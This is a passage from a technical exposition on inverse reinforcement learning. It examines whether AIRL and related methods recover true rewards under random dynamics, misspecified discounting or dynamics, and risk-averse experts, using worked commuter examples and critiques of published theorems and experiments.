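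### A score that depends on luck

AIRL's score for a transition is f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s). The commuter's true reward fits this form, because it depends only on the state: −1 at the junction, −1 on a clear ring road, −6 in a jam, −3 on the last stretch of the back streets and 0 at home. Suppose g is exactly this reward and h is the true soft value of each state. Taking the ring road then scores

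- −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 2.46 = 0.56 if the road turns out to be clear
- −1 + 0.9 × (−6) + 2.46 = −3.94 if it turns out to be jammed

The average is 0.8 × 0.56 + 0.2 × (−3.94) = −0.34, which is the soft advantage, log 0.71. Fu and colleagues therefore describe f in random environments as a single-sample estimate of the advantage.

But the discriminator classifies single transitions, so an estimate that is right only on average isn't good enough. Suppose the learner already matches the expert, so the best discriminator outputs 1/2 for every transition. A discriminator that uses the true reward and values instead outputs 0.71 for a clear evening and 0.03 for a jammed one. It classifies almost every jam as the learner's, although the expert meets jams just as often. Training therefore moves g and h away from the true reward and values.

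For the discriminator to output 1/2 every evening, f must equal log π(a|s) for every next state the action can lead to, so h must be the same for the clear road and the jam. On the last stretch the driver has only one action, whose log-probability is 0, so g there equals h minus 0.9 times the h of home. This makes g the same for both roads too. If we fix the back streets at −3 and home at 0, the clear road and the jam both get −2, the average of −1 and −6 at the old odds.

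This reward reproduces the commute perfectly but has no penalty for jams. When the roadworks cause jams four evenings in five, the ring road's value under this reward is still −2.8 instead of −5.5. The same error appeared earlier, when the trajectory model of entropy assigned 0.75 to both winning and losing a gamble.

### When no score fits

In the commute example, the discriminator can at least reach its optimum, but it can't when different actions lead to the same states with different probabilities. Suppose both routes end on the same stretch of road, which takes ten minutes when clear and an hour when jammed. It is clear for 80% of drivers who take the ring road and 50% of those who take the back streets. The Q-values are −2.8 for the ring road and −4.15 for the back streets, so the soft-optimal expert takes the ring road 79% of the time.

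A state-only g gives the same score for arriving at a clear final stretch whichever route the driver took, but the discriminator would need f to be −0.23 for the ring road and −1.58 for the back streets. Against a learner that already matches the expert, the best compromise is −0.40 for a clear stretch and −0.75 for a jammed one. The learned values of the two stretches then differ by 0.39, while the true values differ by 5.

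The compromise also damages the policy. The learner's training signal is f − log π(a|s), which now averages −0.24 for the ring road and 1.00 for the back streets. A learner that has copied the expert exactly therefore has an incentive to take the back streets more often. If random disturbances allow every action to lead to every next state, AIRL with a state-only g can stay at its optimum only if the expert takes all actions equally often.

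Kang proves a related result for methods that fit values by minimising a squared error. If we compare a state's value with a target computed from one observed next state, the average squared difference exceeds the true squared error by γ² times the variance of the next state's value. For the ring road in the original commute, that variance is 4 and the excess is 0.81 × 4 = 3.24. The excess penalises even the true values because they differ between clear and jammed evenings, and more data doesn't shrink it. Two independent next states from the same state and action would be enough to correct it, but a fixed log typically contains only one.

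An anchor action doesn't fix this problem for AIRL either. The anchor method starts from log π(a|s), but AIRL's score may not equal this when transitions are random. The method may then combine the anchor's known payoff with an incorrect value.

### The right average can hide the wrong reward

One fix is to replace h(s') in the score with its average over next states, E[h(s')|s,a]. With the true reward and values, the score then equals the soft advantage exactly, and the discriminator can output 1/2. Kang shows that this fix still doesn't determine the reward.

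Write δ for the error in the learned reward and Δ for the error in the learned values, as in the deterministic proof. Subtracting the true equation from the learned one gives

$$\delta(s) = \Delta(s) - \gamma\, E[\Delta(s')|s,a] \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

A state-only reward requires δ(s) to be the same for every action, so the average error Δ over next states must be the same for all actions available in s. If transitions are deterministic, each action leads to a single next state, so these next states must all have equal errors. With random transitions, the next states can have quite different errors that still average to the same value for every action.

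Kang's completeness condition rules this out. It requires that Δ be constant if, in every state, its average over next states is the same for all actions. It isn't enough that the actions have different probabilities of reaching each next state.

A small process shows how it can fail. It has four states, s, x, y and z. From s, action 1 leads to y, and action 2 leads to x or z with equal chance. From x, y and z, a single action leads to any of the four states with equal chance. With γ = 0.9, consider these errors:

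| State | Error in value, Δ | Average Δ at the next state | Added reward, δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0 | 1 for either action | −0.9 |
| x | 0 | 0.75 | −0.675 |
| y | 1 | 0.75 | 0.325 |
| z | 2 | 0.75 | 1.325 |

(In the usual notation for shaping, the potential Φ is −Δ.)

Action 1 leads to y and gains 0.325 at the next step. Action 2 gains (−0.675 + 1.325)/2 = 0.325 on average. The probabilities of what happens afterwards are the same from x, y and z, so the added rewards don't change the choice in s and can't be detected from any amount of data from this process.

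Now suppose action 2 always leads to z. The learned reward gives this action 1.325 at the next step and action 1 only 0.325, an advantage of 1 that has nothing to do with the expert's goals. The advantage is 0.9 when discounted to the moment of choice. If the true reward is zero everywhere, the expert still takes each action half the time, but a soft-optimal agent with the learned reward takes action 2 on 71% of visits. An agent that maximises the learned reward takes it every time. The mistake can be arbitrarily large. If every Δ were 100 times as large, the reward would fit the old behaviour equally well and the false advantage would be 90.

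### The missing step in Theorem 5.1

This process satisfies the assumptions of AIRL's Theorem 5.1. The true and learned rewards depend only on the state, and both explain the expert's behavior. All states are linked, because x can lead to any of the four states in one step. According to the theorem, the learned reward should be disentangled from all dynamics, but this reward fails after a single change to the dynamics.

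Fu and colleagues correctly show that the difference between the two rewards must be γE[f(s')] − f(s) for every action, where f is a potential, not the discriminator's score. They then conclude that all successors of a state must have the same potential. That follows if each action has one successor, but with random transitions, only the average potential of the successors must be the same for each action. In the example, the successors of s have errors of 0, 1 and 2. Only one action is available from x, so there is no second average to compare.

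Theorem 5.1 is false as stated for random dynamics. It holds if the dynamics are deterministic, which is also the case where AIRL's discriminator has the right form. For random dynamics, the theorem needs a stricter condition than linked states.

### How much variety the actions need

Cao and colleagues give an exact condition for finite processes. For every state s and every pair of actions a and b, write the equation

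$$\sum_{s'} \big(P(s'|s,a) - P(s'|s,b)\big)\,\Delta(s') = 0.$$

If a state-only reward explains the expert, it is unique up to a constant exactly when the only functions Δ that solve all of these equations are constant. This is the completeness condition written as linear algebra. The four-state process gives one equation, Δ(y) = (Δ(x) + Δ(z))/2. That leaves three degrees of freedom, one of which is the harmless constant.

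A process with n states needs at least n − 1 independent equations. We can get the two missing ones here by adding an action that leads from s to x and another that leads from x to s. The first forces x, y and z to have the same error, and the second forces s to have that error too.

Cao and colleagues also give a condition that is easier to check. It holds when, in every state, the number of actions with linearly independent next-state probabilities equals the number of possible next states. Under this condition, the reward is unique if and only if the states are linked, as with deterministic dynamics. This condition is stricter than the exact one. The repaired process has a unique reward but fails the stricter condition, because x has two actions and four possible next states.

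The commuter's junction also fails the easier condition, with two actions and three possible next states, and here the rewards really are ambiguous. Any rewards for the clear road and the jam that average −2 at the old odds explain the commute. The true pair is −1 and −6, but 0 and −10 fit equally well, as do −3 and +2. After the roadworks, the last pair gives the ring road a value of −0.1, because it assigns jams a positive reward. A third route over the same two stretches of road, clear half the time and jammed half the time, would determine both rewards relative to the back streets.

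Even when the condition holds, the candidates may be hard to tell apart from the data. Cao and colleagues warn that estimates are unstable when the equations are nearly redundant. Suppose action 2 in the four-state process leads to x with probability 0.49 and to z with probability 0.51. The added rewards then favour action 2 by only 0.018 at the moment of choice. An expert with no preference takes action 2 on 50% of visits to s. Under the false reward, the expected share is about 50.45%. An observer would need nearly 50,000 visits to s for the margin of error to shrink to that difference.

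### Averaging with a learned model

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*, propose a practical repair for the score. Their method learns a model of the dynamics, written T̂, and uses it to compute the average that AIRL replaces with a single observed outcome. The discriminator has the same form as AIRL's, but its score is

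$$f(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,E_{\hat T}[\varphi(s')|s,a] - \varphi(s),$$

where R is the learned reward and φ is a learned potential. If the model is accurate, the true reward and values now produce −0.34 for the ring road whether or not it turns out to be jammed.

The dynamics model is a set of neural networks that each predict a bell curve over next states. After a warm-up period in which only the model learns, each round of training has five steps:

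1. Run the policy and store its transitions.
2. Fit the dynamics model to the stored transitions by maximum likelihood.
3. Use the model to generate short imaginary trajectories, four steps long in the experiments.
4. Train the discriminator to separate expert data from the policy's data.
5. Improve the policy on a mixture of real and imaginary data, with log D − log(1 − D) as its reward.

The share of imaginary data starts low and grows as the model improves. The method can also reuse old transitions, while AIRL and GAIL need fresh ones from each version of the policy. It should therefore need much less interaction with the real environment, whether or not it learns a better reward.

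Zhan and colleagues also prove a result linking the discriminator to maximum causal entropy. Suppose the process is undiscounted, and f and π are already the soft advantage and soft-optimal policy for the current reward. Adjusting the discriminator then changes the parameters in the same direction as maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations under the causal-entropy model. Unlike the trajectory model, the causal-entropy model does not treat luck as something the agent chose.

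However, R can depend on the action, so the reward is no more unique than in AIRL's action-dependent version. The discriminator could reach its optimum without a dynamics model if φ were zero and R were log π(a|s). The dynamics model may make training easier, but it doesn't identify which part of the soft advantage is reward.

Even with a state-only R, as Kang points out, a unique reward would still require the completeness condition or some other assumption.

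### A bound on the distance between two sets

Zhan and colleagues give a guarantee that seems to concern the reward itself. Let ε be the error of the dynamics model, measured by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Let Rmax be the largest absolute reward and |S| the number of states. For every reward R that explains the expert under the true dynamics, their theorem says there is a reward R̂ that explains the expert under the learned dynamics and satisfies

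$$\|R - \hat R\| \le \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,|S|\,\varepsilon\,R_{\max},$$

where the left side is the largest difference over all states and actions.

The proof uses the formula for rewards that make a policy exactly optimal. It keeps R's state values and action penalties fixed but recomputes the reward with the learned dynamics. The two rewards then differ only because the average value of the next state differs. State values can't exceed Rmax/(1 − γ), so a small error in the dynamics produces a limited error in the reward.

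This pairs each compatible reward with a nearby one in another set of compatible rewards. It doesn't identify which pair contains the expert's true reward or guarantee that the algorithm will find it. With a perfect model, ε is zero and the two sets are the same, but this doesn't remove any shaped rewards from the set.

The bound is also weak. With γ = 0.99, 100 states and ε = 0.01, it is 99 × 100 × 0.01 × Rmax = 99 Rmax. Any two rewards between −Rmax and Rmax differ by at most 2 Rmax, so the bound doesn't restrict them any further. For a robot with continuous states, |S| is infinite, so the bound is too.

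The factor |S| seems unnecessary, because total variation distance already adds up the differences over all next states. Without it, the same argument gives 2γεRmax/(1 − γ), or 1.98 Rmax in this example, which barely improves on knowing nothing. Both versions also require ε to limit the error in every state and action. The paper's assumption limits only an average over the states in the data, so the model could be much worse in states that the policy rarely visits.

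A second theorem bounds the difference in value between the optimal policies for the paired rewards, each in its own dynamics. With the same numbers, that bound is about 20,000 Rmax, although no policy can earn more than 100 Rmax. Zhan and colleagues' experiments on a noisy simulated robot did show the expected trend, with larger networks giving more accurate dynamics models and better policies, though the gains shrank as the model error fell.

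### Results on noisy robots

Zhan and colleagues tested the method on five simulated control tasks with added Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.5). The learners had no information about the noise. The table gives each method's best average return with 10 expert trajectories. DAC (discriminator actor-critic) is an adversarial imitation method that reuses old data but has no shaping term.

| | Expert | GAIL | AIRL | DAC | Zhan and colleagues |
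|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3109 | 1263 | 1170 | 101 | 2509 |
| Half-Cheetah | 1567 | 369 | 464 | 10 | 889 |
| Hopper | 1786 | 1267 | 2092 | 1000 | 2408 |
| Double pendulum | 131 | 155 | 163 | 101 | 193 |
| Pendulum | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |

On Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot, the new method scored about twice as much as AIRL and GAIL. On the three larger robots, the new method and DAC trained for 1 million steps, while AIRL and GAIL trained for 10 million. The text gives five random seeds for each experiment, but the list of settings and the learning-curve captions give three. Scores varied widely in some cases, with a standard deviation of 860 for the new method on Walker2d.

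The new method's lead is smaller with more demonstrations. With 1,000 trajectories, DAC outscored it on Walker2d, 3531 to 3498, and GAIL scored slightly higher than it on the double pendulum. On robots without noise, the new method roughly matched the best alternative on most tasks but fell well behind on Half-Cheetah, where it scored 6510, compared with 10,102 for DAC and 13,499 for the expert. Zhan and colleagues suggest that their dynamics model was too inaccurate for this task.

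They also tried two Atari games in which the controls sometimes repeat the previous action. The learner saw only the screen and had 10 demonstrations. After 400,000 training steps, the results were:

| | Expert | AIRL adapted to images | Zhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 446 | 148 | 323 |
| BattleZone | 22,300 | 1200 | 14,400 |

These are large gains over the adapted AIRL, but two games are a small sample, and the method still performed well below the expert in both.

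It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from fixing AIRL's score. More demonstrations don't remove AIRL's mismatch under random dynamics, yet its performance on noisy Walker2d rose from 1170 with 10 trajectories to 1741 with 100 and 3051 with 1,000. Lack of data therefore probably explains much of its poor performance. The new method also differs from AIRL in its policy optimiser, its reuse of old data and its imaginary trajectories.

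One ablation removed the imaginary trajectories to measure their contribution. On noisy Hopper with 1,000 demonstrations, the method scored 2799 with them and 2695 without them, compared with 2007 for DAC. The imaginary data therefore mattered little for the final score, though they made learning faster. The paper's ablations don't isolate the effect of the repair, which would require comparing a potential averaged over next states with one evaluated at the observed next state, with everything else equal.

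Zhan and colleagues interpret the robot results as evidence that their method recovers the reward more closely. That doesn't follow, because the results only measure imitation in the environment where the learner trained. They can help test whether AIRL's score interferes with copying the expert under noise, but they can't be used to detect hidden shaping, because it leaves the policy in that environment unchanged.

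## Do the learned rewards work in changed environments?

A transfer test can expose hidden shaping, because the shaping may no longer cancel once the dynamics change. Fu and colleagues ran three such tests in 2017, and state-only AIRL did well in all of them. Later researchers had less success with the method.

### A moving wall and a disabled ant

In each test, Fu and colleagues learned a reward from an expert in one environment, changed the environment, and trained a new policy on the learned reward. In the two simulated control tasks, they also trained a policy on the true reward and ran GAIL's policy in the changed environment without retraining it.

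Fu and colleagues first tested the learned rewards on the small random processes with 16 states and 4 actions. After learning the rewards, they drew new transition probabilities. A policy trained on the state-only reward was optimal in the new process, while one trained on the action-dependent reward did only slightly better than acting at random.

In the second task, a point had to get around a wall in a small maze to reach a target. The way around was on the left during the demonstrations and on the right during the test. State-only AIRL was the one method that consistently reached the target. The action-dependent rewards encouraged the old route, which was now blocked.

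The third test changed the robot instead of its surroundings. The expert was a four-legged ant running forwards, and the test disabled and shrank its two front legs. These are average true rewards over five runs:

| Method | Score on the disabled ant |
|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |
| State-only AIRL | 130.3 |
| Whole trajectories, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| Whole trajectories, action-dependent reward | −44.8 |
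| GAIL's policy, copied over | −58.8 |

With the state-only AIRL reward, the ant learned to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, a gait the expert had never shown. With the alternative methods, it didn't move forwards at all. This is good evidence that the reward captured something about the goal and not just the old movements. But Fu and colleagues overstate the result when they say that their rewards lead to "optimal or near-optimal behavior", since the ant's score was 41% as high as with the true reward. The failure of the whole-trajectory method is also weak evidence about reward ambiguity, because that method was already bad at copying the healthy ant.

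If the discriminator is trained only to separate the expert from the current learner, it can forget what it learned about the clumsy behaviour of earlier learners. The reward then gives poor guidance to a new policy, which starts out clumsy. Fu and colleagues reduced this problem by also training the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds.

### Why random processes make an easy test

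A random process is close to the best case for recovering a state-only reward. Hidden shaping survives only if, in every state, the average error in the learned values is the same after each action. With four actions, that gives three equations per state, or 48 for 16 unknown potentials. Setting all the potentials equal always solves these equations, so 15 independent ones rule out every other solution. If each action can lead to any state, with probabilities drawn at random, at least 15 will almost certainly be independent. Even two actions per state would normally be enough, whereas the four-state process in which hidden shaping survived had only one equation.

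It is less clear how AIRL found the right reward in this test. If transitions were random in this sense, AIRL's usual score would have depended on chance, and the true reward would not have given the best discriminator. Fu and colleagues trained the policy with soft value iteration, which uses exact transition probabilities. Perhaps the discriminator used them too, or perhaps each action led to a single randomly chosen state, but they don't say.

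### A condition on the wrong matrix

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list three papers from 2020 to 2022 in which AIRL's rewards transferred poorly. Those papers attributed this to the requirement that all states be linked, or to gaps in the proof that AIRL recovers the reward. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute it to the reinforcement learning algorithm used inside AIRL. To support this, they propose a new condition for transfer and argue that large environments almost always meet it.

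Let P be the matrix of probabilities that the expert moves from one state to another, averaged over its actions, and let I be the identity matrix. The condition is that P − I has rank n − 1, where n is the number of states and rank counts the independent rows. Write δ for the error in the learned reward and Δ for the error in the learned values, as before. The proof then runs as follows:

1. For every state and every action, δ(s) = Δ(s) − γE[Δ(s')|s,a].
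2. Averaging over the expert's actions gives δ = (I − γP)Δ.
3. If P − I has rank n − 1 and γ approaches 1, the solutions of (γP − I)X = 0 approach constants.
4. So Δ is constant, and therefore δ is too.

Step 2 discards the information that identifies the reward. The original equation must hold for each action separately, which limits Δ. After averaging, there is only one equation per state, and any Δ satisfies it with a suitable δ.

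Step 3 then solves the equation with zero on the right-hand side, which amounts to assuming that the learned reward has no error. Without that assumption, any reward error can satisfy the equation if it is paired with a matching error in the values. This is because γP − I is always invertible for γ below 1, since no eigenvalue of P is larger than 1 in absolute value. Invertibility also means that γP − I has rank n, not the rank n − 1 that the theorem initially requires.

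The simplest counterexample is a process with one action per state, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. P − I has rank n − 1, but the agent never makes a choice, so we can't learn anything about its reward from its behaviour. The ferry that always crosses the river also meets the condition, and we couldn't tell from the pilot's behaviour whether one bank was better than the other. Both remain counterexamples as γ approaches 1.

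The condition isn't necessary either, although Zhang and colleagues claim that it is. In an earlier paper with two of the same authors, *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) give an example with three states. The agent can't leave the first or last state, and the middle one leads to each of the three with probability 1/3. P − I has rank 1 here, and they conclude that AIRL can't recover the reward even though all the states are linked. But suppose the expert has three actions in the middle state, each leading to a different state, and takes them equally often. Its choices then reveal how the three states compare in value, and a state-only reward is unique up to a constant. If the expert instead has only one action there, which leads to one of the three states at random, its behaviour reveals nothing about the reward. P is the same in both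 cases, so no condition on P alone can determine whether the reward is recoverable.

### Large random environments

The second half of the argument uses random matrix theory, which studies the typical properties of large matrices with random entries. Since the real P is unknown, Zhang and colleagues assume that every possible set of next-state probabilities is equally likely. They prove that P − I then has one singular value of exactly 0 and, with high probability, all the others are close to 1, so the rank is n − 1. Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches vectors in different directions, and the rank is the number of singular values that aren't zero. Their simulations with 900 and 2,500 states agree with the theorem.

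In a large process of this kind, every entry of P is tiny, and applying P is almost the same as averaging over all states. Subtracting the identity from P therefore removes constants and leaves everything else nearly unchanged in size.

Mazes and robots are different, because an agent can't move from any state to any other in one step. In a 50-by-50 maze without obstacles, where the expert moves in each of the four directions equally often and stays put when it hits the edge, the smallest nonzero singular value of P − I is about 0.001, not close to 1. Zhang and colleagues extend their proof to a limited number of obstacles, but in their simulations the singular values moved away from 1 as the barriers got wider.

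Large random processes are bad places to learn a reward. With 16 states and probabilities drawn in this way, switching actions typically changes the chance of reaching a given state by about 8 percentage points, compared with about 0.06 percentage points with 2,500 states. In the larger processes, all actions scatter the agent over the states in nearly the same way, so the expert has little reason to prefer one, and its choices carry little information about the reward. P − I doesn't capture this because it compares where the agent is with where it goes next, instead of comparing the actions.

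### Two algorithms for two jobs

The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that AIRL's assumptions are at fault. The claim about the training algorithm could still be right, and the experiments test it more directly by comparing two algorithms. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) learns only from data that the current policy has just collected. SAC (soft actor-critic) also reuses old data, which makes it faster, and adds its own entropy bonus.

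Zhang and colleagues use PPO while learning the reward and SAC to train the new policy in the changed environment. They tested this combination on five transfers: three between mazes with different walls, one from the healthy ant to the disabled one, and one to an ant with legs twice as long. With five random seeds per method, it did best on all five transfers and came close to SAC trained on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly whichever algorithm trained the new policy. Using PPO for both steps worked well in the simplest maze transfer but was clearly worse than the combination overall. The results are reported only as learning curves, so they can't be compared directly with the 130.3 from 2017.

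*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also checked whether success depended on when training stopped. It reports good transfer from the final reward and from five rewards saved at random times late in training, on both the maze and the ant.

The choice of algorithm matters a lot, at least on these tasks, because the same learned reward can work well with SAC and poorly with PPO. A poor transfer score doesn't prove that the reward is wrong, since the new policy may have failed to maximise it. That could explain some of the earlier failures.

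It is less certain why SAC learns worse rewards. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to noise in the updates from the weights that correct for old data having come from a different policy. Standard SAC doesn't use such weights, so their calculation doesn't obviously apply to it. The earlier paper attributes the problem to SAC's entropy bonus, but its proof assumes an expert who maximises reward alone, while AIRL's theory assumes a soft-optimal one. A related problem doesn't depend on that assumption. AIRL's training signal, f − log π, already includes an entropy bonus, and SAC adds a second, so a learner that had copied the expert exactly would gain by becoming more random.

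As published, the AIRL algorithm transfers its whole training signal to the new environment, including the shaping term and the old policy's log-probabilities. That signal is zero everywhere at equilibrium, so the experiments presumably used the state-only reward g instead.

All these tasks come from the same two families as the 2017 tests and involve reaching a place or running forwards, for which a state-only reward is a natural choice. More recent work relies less on restricting the reward and more on varying the environment. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) start from the result that a reward can transfer if the expert gives demonstrations under sufficiently different dynamics. Demonstrations take effort to collect, so their method first cycles through the available dynamics to get a reliable estimate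 of the reward, then picks the dynamics that will reduce its uncertainty most. They prove a bound on the number of demonstrations needed for the reward to transfer to any dynamics, and the bound's rate doesn't depend on how many environments are available. They also report that the method needs significantly fewer demonstrations in experiments.

### When the reward depends on actions

A state-only reward can transfer perfectly only if the expert's goal depends only on states. The restriction can also hurt imitation, most clearly on Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, where it cut AIRL's score from 1839.8 to 891.9.

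In the standard version of this task from OpenAI Gym, a collection of reinforcement learning environments, the reward does depend on actions. It is the robot's forward speed minus 0.1 times the sum of its squared motor commands. The second term penalises effort, which a state-only reward can't do directly.

This penalty is probably too small to explain the whole gap. The robot has six motors with commands between −1 and 1, so the penalty is at most 0.6 per step, or 600 over the standard 1,000 steps. A policy that maximised speed and ignored effort would run at least as fast as the expert, which scored 1811.2, so it would score at least 1811.2 − 600 = 1211.2. State-only AIRL scored about 320 less than that. Fu and colleagues don't give the task's reward formula, but if they used this version, something else must also have lowered the score. The form of the reward function may be one cause.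 They call the action-dependent reward in this comparison "unrestricted", but elsewhere describe a linear reward term for AIRL, so the two versions may have differed in more than their access to actions.

### How far apart are two rewards?

The expert may also differ from the assumed model. To find out how much damage this does, we need a way to measure the error in the inferred reward. Comparing reward values directly doesn't work, because doubling a reward can change its values enormously without changing how it ranks policies. Negating a tiny reward reverses the ranking of all policies but barely changes the values.

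Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a measure called the STARC distance, which works in three steps:

1. Replace each reward with the smallest one, in the least-squares sense, that differs from it only by potential shaping and S'-redistribution.
2. Rescale both results to length 1.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between them.

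The distance lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 when (after the first two steps) one reward is the negative of the other. Many of the results concern a distance of 0.5, which is a large error. Skalse and Abate describe rewards this far apart as nearly orthogonal, which is a little loose, since the angle between them is 60 degrees and orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart.

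The distance applies to one environment at a time, so a distance of 0 doesn't guarantee that a reward will transfer to another. In the three-state process, the shaped reward that gives 9 for b is at distance 0 from the true reward while b leads to Y. After b is rerouted to X, an agent that maximises the shaped reward takes the wrong action.

### Which mistakes about the expert are harmless?

Assuming the wrong temperature is harmless by this measure, because it rescales the reward without changing the order of policies, however large the error. If the driver's temperature is 0.5 and the observer assumes 1, the inferred reward is twice the true one, apart from the usual ambiguity.

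Skalse and Abate also show that, under a soft-optimal model, the inferred reward stays close to the true one if and only if the real expert behaves exactly as a soft-optimal expert would with a slightly different reward. A driver who thinks jams last a minute longer than they do, but otherwise follows the model, meets this condition. A model that assumes an exactly optimal expert cannot meet a small error threshold, because it leaves large errors in the reward even when the expert fits it perfectly.

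Skalse and Abate prove that, in any model where behaviour changes continuously with the reward, nearly soft-optimal behaviour doesn't guarantee that the learned reward is nearly correct. If a driver's rewards are a hundredth of the usual size, the gap between the two routes is 0.009 instead of 0.9, and the driver takes the ring road on 50.2% of evenings. A driver with the opposite preferences takes it on 49.8%. Their rewards are at distance 1, the maximum, but it would take about 190,000 evenings for the margin of error around 50.2% to exclude 50%. Requiring all rewards to have the same overall size doesn't help, because nearly all of that size could be shaping.

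This result covers only the worst case over all possible rewards. The problem arises in this example because the driver has almost no preference between the routes. If the driver took the ring road on 71% of evenings, an error of two or three percentage points would not reverse the inferred preference.

### Slightly wrong discounting or dynamics

The other two results, which are more surprising, are about an observer who has the wrong discount factor or the wrong dynamics. In both cases, the inferred reward can be at a distance of at least d from the true one, for any d below 0.5, however small the error is. The only exception is for a wrong discount factor in an environment where actions don't affect the next state.

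In the three-state process, suppose the expert receives 1 for a and 0 for everything else, and discounts at 0.9. The observer assumes 0.91. Under that assumption, the following reward explains the expert's behaviour perfectly:

- 1 for a
- 91 for b
- −9 for every later step in Y

With a discount factor of 0.91, the steps in Y add up to −91, which cancels the 91 for b. With the correct factor of 0.9, they add up to only −81. That leaves b worth 10 and a worth 1, so an agent that maximises this reward takes the wrong action even in the original environment. The error arises because shaping cancels only with the discount factor it was calculated for, and larger potentials would make it larger.

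S'-redistribution fails in the same way when the assumed dynamics are slightly wrong. Suppose the observer thinks the ring road jams on 21% of evenings, when the true figure is 20%. Rewards of −106 for finding the road clear and +394 for finding it jammed average −1 at the assumed odds, so they fit the commute. At the true odds they average −6, which lowers the ring road's value from −2.8 to −7.8 and makes the back streets look better at −3.7. Storing a single reward for each state and action doesn't fix this, because potential shaping also relies on the assumed dynamics to cancel.

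This is the same transfer problem, but caused by the observer's mistake instead of a real change to the environment. Such mistakes are hard to avoid when the expert is human. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely.

However, these examples need extreme rewards, and restricting the reward can exclude them. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and an expert chooses a 80% of the time because it prefers being in X. With a discount factor of 0.9, the observer infers that the reward per step is 0.154 higher in X than in Y. With 0.91, it infers a difference of 0.137, which is an error of 11% but still ranks X above Y. Skalse and Abate suggest that restrictions like this might avoid some of their negative results, but warn that the restricted class must contain the true reward. A state-only class doesn't contain Half-Cheetah's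 reward if that reward penalises effort.

Experiments also suggest that typical errors are more manageable than the worst case. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues that tried many models of human decision-making from psychology. A wrong model could lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model became more accurate.

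## Can behaviour separate aversion to risk from a different reward?

An observer can also be wrong about how the expert treats uncertain outcomes. The models so far assume a risk-neutral expert, who judges a gamble by its average reward. An observer who uses them will therefore mistake a driver's aversion to the risk of an occasional jam for a lower reward.

### Two experts who refuse the same gamble

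Suppose an expert chooses a certain reward of 1 over a gamble with an even chance of winning a prize or getting nothing. Expert A values the prize at 3 but judges a gamble by the average over its worst half. The worst half of this gamble consists entirely of losses, so A values it at 0. Expert B is risk-neutral but values the prize at only 1.9, so the gamble is worth 0.95 to B. Both experts refuse the gamble, so observing this choice, however many times, can't tell us whether an expert is averse to risk or values the prize less.

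Other offers do separate them. The numbers in brackets are what each expert thinks the gamble or prize is worth.

| Offer | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Sure 1, or a 50% chance of the prize | Sure 1 (0) | Sure 1 (0.95) |
| Sure 1, or a 60% chance of the prize | Sure 1 (0.6) | Gamble (1.14) |
| Sure 2.5, or the prize for certain | Prize (3) | Sure 2.5 (1.9) |

At a 60% chance of winning, wins make up a fifth of A's worst half of outcomes, which gives 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. Offering the prize for certain removes the risk, so the expert's choice depends only on how much it values the prize. Once we know that A values the prize at more than 2.5, we also know that a risk-neutral expert with the same reward would value the gamble at even odds at more than 1.25, so A's refusal of that gamble must come from an aversion to risk.

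### Why varying the odds can fail

A's rule is conditional value at risk (CVaR) at a level of 50%. CVaR at level α is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks it approaches the worst case. Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, give a formula that works for discrete outcomes. Translated from costs into rewards, it is

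$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_{c}\Big\{c - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,E\big[\max(c - R,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The best c is the reward at the edge of the worst fraction. For the commuter, the ring road gives a discounted total of −1.9 on a clear evening and −6.4 on a jammed one. At α = 0.5 the best c is −1.9, and the formula gives −1.9 − 2 × 0.2 × 4.5 = −3.7. This happens to equal the value of the back streets, so a driver who considers less than the worst half of outcomes takes the back streets every evening.

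Suppose one driver judges a road by the worst half of outcomes, and another is risk-neutral but assigns a jam a reward of −11 instead of −6. If the ring road jams with probability q, both value it at −1.9 − 9q, as long as q is at most one half. Someone who watches them at jam rates of 10%, 20% and 40% still can't tell them apart, because judging by the worst half doubles the weight on a jam, which has the same effect as doubling the difference in reward between a jam and a clear road.

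The two drivers differ only when jams are common. After the roadworks, with jams on four evenings in five, the ring road is worth −6.4 to the driver who judges by the worst half and −9.1 to the one who hates jams. If the only alternative is a diversion worth −8, the driver who hates jams takes it and the other stays on the ring road.

An older way to model caution assumes that the expert maximises the average of U(R), where the utility function U converts an amount of reward R into how much the expert values it. A concave U, which flattens as the reward grows, makes the expert risk-averse, and a convex U makes the expert risk-seeking. In a one-off choice, this expert behaves like a risk-neutral expert whose reward for each outcome is U(R), whatever the odds, because both maximise the same average. The distinction between utility and reward is then meaningful only if we can measure the reward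 independently, for example in money.

Risk aversion can also *reduce* reward ambiguity if we already know the expert's attitude to risk. A risk-neutral driver's behaviour couldn't rule out the earlier false reward of −2 for finding the ring road clear and +3 for finding it jammed. Under that reward, the totals become −2.9 on clear evenings and −2.4 on jammed ones, so the worst half averages −2.9 instead of −3.7. A driver who judges by the worst half would prefer the ring road under the false reward but be indifferent under the true one. Potential shaping still can't be detected if the starting state has a potential of zero, because it then leaves every trajectory's total unchanged.

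### Sets of feared probabilities

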